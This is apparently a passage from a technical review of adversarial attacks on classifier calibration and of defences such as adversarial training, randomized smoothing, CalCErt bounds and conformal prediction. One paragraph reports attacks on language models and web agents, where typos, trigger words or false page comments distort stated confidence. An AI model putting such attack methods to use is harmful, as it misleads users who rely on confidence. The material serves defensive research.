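Confidence is easier to lower than to raise. Starting from about 0.9, the attack needed an average of 9 queries to lower the ResNet-50's confidence by ten points and 37 to raise it by as much. For a vision transformer, it needed 20 queries to lower confidence and 884 to raise it. The softmax explains part of this difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 requires changing the gap between the logits by 0.8, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 requires changing the gap by 2.4.

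Detectors built for ordinary attacks also did worse against calibration attacks. One that uses the frequencies in an image had an AUC of 1.00 against the usual Square attack on CIFAR-100, but 0.71 against its underconfidence version and 0.52 against its overconfidence version.

### Whether adversarially trained networks resist

Adversarial training should give some resistance to the maximum miscalibration attack. The attack lowers confidence in right answers, which reduces the true-class probability, and raises confidence in wrong answers, which usually reduces it too because less is left for the correct class. A lower true-class probability means a higher cross-entropy loss, and adversarial training already works against any permitted change that raises this loss. But the theory gives no guarantee at the losses that real networks reach. An attacker can bring a right answer down to a tie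 at a loss of only 0.69, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier had average losses above 1.

Obadinma and colleagues ran the maximum miscalibration attack on several defended CIFAR-100 classifiers. The last row covers three adversarially trained wide ResNets from the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 88.1% | 0.05 | 0.61 |
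| ResNet-50, temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50, trained on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50, compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Three leaderboard networks | 62–69% | 0.14–0.19 | 0.21–0.25 |

Adversarial training reduced calibration error under attack by amounts that varied with the data and the network. On German traffic signs, the ResNet-50's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.16, with 96.2% accuracy. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, ECE fell only from 0.62 to 0.52. Training directly on calibration attacks was less effective than ordinary adversarial training. The published query counts suggest that these tests used the black-box attack, so an attacker with access to gradients might do more damage.

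The leaderboard networks changed least under attack, but Obadinma and colleagues consider them unsuitable where calibration matters because their ECE was already high beforehand. Temperature scaling can correct much of that error, so this objection is not decisive, but a temperature below 1 would also magnify the attack's effect on most confidences.

A more serious problem is that an attack can lower the ECE and still make a threshold useless. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 100 pictures right, with a confidence of 0.5 in every right answer and 0.3 in every wrong one, so that a threshold of 0.4 separates them. If an attack moves all 100 confidences to 0.4, the ECE falls from 0.42 to 0.20, but the confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The small rise in ECE for the leaderboard networks is therefore weak evidence that their confidence still does so. Chen and colleagues'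 finding that forced rejections added few failures at a lenient threshold is more direct evidence.

Compression scaling has the opposite weakness. Obadinma and colleagues assumed that an accurate classifier should mostly be confident, so they designed the method to move low confidences into a narrower range of high ones. This lowers the ECE of an accurate classifier under almost any attack. But if the mapping still ranks answers in the same order, as it appears to, it does not improve a rejection rule.

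### Graph networks and language models

In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network partly by their links, such as research papers by their citations. The attacker adds or removes links of the target node. Changing one link is a large step compared with slightly changing a pixel, so it can easily flip the label, which the attack must leave unchanged. Their direct adaptation of the underconfidence attack by Obadinma and colleagues failed on 24 of 100 nodes.

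Their own method pushes the output towards equal probabilities for all classes instead of a tie between two. It estimates which link changes would flip the label and gives them less weight. If the label flips anyway, the method tries to restore it in the next step. It also keeps several altered graphs at once instead of only making the best change at each step. This attack succeeded on all 100 nodes and lowered confidence by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.29 for the direct adaptation. Random link changes lowered it by 0.24, so much of the drop can be achieved without a targeted search.

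On Cora, a citation network with seven classes, the attack raised the calibration error of a temperature-scaled neural network from about 0.045 to 0.089. The increase looks small compared with the drop in confidence, probably because the reported errors are averages over classes. Moving 0.36 of probability from the predicted class to the other six changes the probabilities by 0.72 in total, or an average of about 0.10 per class.

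Dang and colleagues also present a theorem that more accurate networks are more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. For underconfidence this is right, since an attacker who brings every confidence down to 1/K causes an ECE of the accuracy minus 1/K. For overconfidence they give

$$\frac{(K-2)\,\mathrm{acc}+1}{K}$$

where acc is the accuracy. This can't be correct. A classifier that is always right and always certain is perfectly calibrated, but the formula gives it an error of 1 − 1/K. The proof counts a confident, correct "dog" as a miscalibrated zero for "cat". With the usual ECE, full overconfidence causes an error of 1 minus the accuracy, so accurate networks are less vulnerable to it. This agrees with the ResNet-50 results above. The graph networks had ordinary training, so these experiments don't test whether adversarial training would help.

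Good calibration on clean inputs also gave little protection against attacks on language models, which change text instead of pixels. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the confidence that models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 state in words. Typos, synonyms and added trigger words lowered average confidence by up to 30%, and most defences did not help or made matters worse. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, tested four fast decision models, which choose an action on a web page and return its probability without reasoning first. Their average ECE rose from 2.6% on 1,440 clean tasks to about 36% when a comment on the page contained a false result or a false reading of the data. One model, Jev 1.13, chose correctly on only 37% of the pages with a false result, with an average confidence of 83%. Raising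 the confidence threshold did not reliably remove the errors. Nothing suggests that any of these models had adversarial training in the sense used here, so the results don't show how such training would affect their confidence.

### Bounds on confidence

Attacks can show that a model's confidence is fragile, but we can't conclude that it is stable just because an attack fails. Guaranteeing stability requires a limit on how far any permitted change to the input can move the confidence.

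Randomized smoothing provides one by changing the classifier. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture and averages the network's outputs. Let g(x) be the average probability of a class, σ the standard deviation of the noise and R the attacker's ℓ2 radius. For every permitted change δ,

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(g(x))-\frac R\sigma\Big)\le g(x+\delta)\le\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(g(x))+\frac R\sigma\Big)$$

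where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If "cat" has an average probability of 0.9 and both σ and R are 0.25, no attack within the radius can move it below 0.61 or above 0.99. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, the lower limit falls to 0.24. More noise would narrow the range, but it would also make the picture harder to classify.

The inequality holds for any network, because the averaging causes the slow change. In practice the defender estimates the average from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each prediction takes many runs of the network. Obadinma and colleagues computed lower limits of this kind for clean pictures and for pictures from their calibration attacks, and found no significant difference, though the attacks did lower the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

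Limits on individual confidences lead to a limit on the calibration error. Suppose the attacker can't change the label of picture i and can move its confidence only between $l_i$ and $u_i$. Then for n pictures,

$$\mathrm{ECE}\le\frac1n\Big(\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_i)+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_i\Big)$$

because averaging within bins can only reduce the gap between confidence and correctness. If 90 of 100 answers are right and every confidence can range from 0.61 to 0.99, the bound is 0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.45. An attacker who reached all of these limits would cause exactly that error. Even a valid guarantee can thus permit severe miscalibration. As Obadinma and colleagues describe it, *Certified Calibration* by Emde and colleagues (2023) builds on certified confidences in this way to bound the worst calibration error an attacker can cause.

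The other common approach uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. If the confidence has the constant L, an input change of size R changes the confidence by at most L × R. Multiplying limits for each layer gives a valid constant for the whole network, but the product is usually far too large to be useful. Tighter methods exist, but they are too slow for modern networks.

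### CalCErt

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, avoid this difficulty by estimating the constant. Their method applies to any trained classifier that has gradients, and works as follows:

1. Sort held-out pictures into bins by confidence, and measure the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin.
2. For each picture, compute the gradient of the confidence with respect to the pixels. The length of this gradient serves as the local Lipschitz constant. The largest value in bin k is $L_k$.
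3. Cut a margin of at least $L_kR$ from both ends of the bin, so that an attacker should not be able to move the remaining pictures into another bin.
4. Add a term from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over m independent pictures is likely to be from the true average.

The resulting bound on the gap under attack is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cal}}_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}}+L_kR$$

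where the first term is the measured gap, $m_k$ is the number of pictures left in the bin, and α is the permitted chance of error, which Fillioux and colleagues set to 5%. They used an ℓ2 radius of 0.1.

If the largest gradient in a bin for confidences from 0.8 to 0.9 has length 0.3, the margin is 0.03, and only pictures with confidences from 0.83 to 0.87 remain. If there are 100 of them, with an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, the bound is 0.05 + 0.136 + 0.03, or about 0.22. If the largest gradient had length 0.5, no pictures would remain.

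Fillioux and colleagues tested CalCErt on 11 medical classification tasks, with vision transformers of three sizes and a ResNet-18, under bounded noise and four gradient attacks. On the eight tasks where test images resembled the held-out ones, the gap stayed below CalCErt's bound in 90% to 99% of bins. For two simpler methods, which measure the gap on perturbed images and use it as the bound, their bounds held in less than half of bins. On the other three tasks, where the training and test data differ, CalCErt's bound often held in around 60% or more of bins with the transformers but in as few as 23% with the ResNet-18.

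These bounds are not true certificates, because the gradient at a picture describes only its immediate surroundings, and the confidence may change much faster a short distance away. The problem is clearest when very large logits make the gradient round to zero. CalCErt's bounds would then allow no change in confidence, even if an adversarial example lies within the radius. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient gives only a first-order approximation.

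The treatment of accuracy has another gap, because Hoeffding's inequality accounts for sampling error but not for an attacker who changes the predicted labels. With a million pictures in a bin, its term would almost vanish, even though an attack could still lower the accuracy. A true Lipschitz constant would solve this for bins with confidence above one half. To change a label, an attacker has to pass through a tie between two classes, where the confidence is at most one half, so a picture that can't leave a bin above one half keeps its label. In lower bins, the label can change while the confidence stays the same.

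The results fit these objections. The method permits a 5% chance of error, but in some tests the gap exceeded the bound in about 10% of bins. Chance in small test bins may explain some of this. The bounds are also loose: for the two smaller transformers on the eight matching tasks, the bound and the measured gap differed by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, and the largest possible gap is 1. CalCErt is better understood as a cautious estimate of how calibration will hold up. Fillioux and colleagues note that training for smaller Lipschitz constants could tighten the bounds, but they wanted a method for existing networks.

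### Prediction sets under attack

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee, that its label sets include the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the split version, the defender sets aside some labelled pictures for calibration and records the probability the model assigns to each picture's correct label. If about 90% of these probabilities are at least 0.2, the set for a new picture contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A picture with 0.55 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and little for anything else gets the set {cat, dog}.

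The guarantee requires the new pictures to come from the same source as the calibration pictures, and an attack breaks this condition by lowering the true-class probability. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* examines the simple remedy of attacking the calibration pictures as well. This lowers the cutoff, so the sets grow and include the right label more often. If the real attack is equally strong, the calibration pictures and the new pictures are comparable again. A stronger real attack makes coverage too low, meaning too few sets contain the right label, while a weaker one makes the sets larger than necessary.

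The defender rarely knows the attack strength in advance, so the paper also examines which strengths keep coverage close to the target. For small attacks, its theory predicts that a stronger calibration attack shifts this range without changing its length. The experiments on CIFAR-10 roughly agree. For a vision transformer trained at radius 4/255 and calibrated at 8/255, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for real attacks from 6/255 to 11/255. With calibration at 16/255, the range was 14/255 to 20/255.

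The table shows the effect of adversarial training, with calibration at 8/255 throughout.

| Training radius | Coverage, attack of 2/255 | Coverage, 8/255 | Coverage, 14/255 | Labels per set, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.4 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.5 |

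The ordinary network reaches its target only by listing eight of the ten classes, which tells the user almost nothing. Adversarial training makes the sets smaller because it keeps the true-class probability higher under attack. This raises the cutoff and leaves less probability for wrong labels, so fewer of them get in. (The paper's theorem states one inequality in this argument the wrong way round, but the reasoning in its proof supports the conclusion.)

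The last two rows look suspect. Their coverage is far below target under the weakest attack and rises as the attack gets stronger, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The result for the network trained at 12/255 also seems too good. It had 89.9% coverage with 1.03 labels per set when both calibration and test attacks had radius 16/255. Sets that small are possible only if the network's most probable label was right on at least 77% of the attacked pictures, while the best network on RobustBench reaches 75% at half that radius.

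All the attacks in these experiments, including those used for training, take a single gradient step. Networks trained on large single-step attacks can learn to recognise the perturbation, and then fail on cleaner images and against multi-step attacks. This probably happened at 12/255 and 16/255. The drop in set size from 8.0 to 4.4 labels at a training radius of 4/255 is more believable, but a multi-step attack would probably reduce the coverage of those sets too, unless the defender also calibrated against it.
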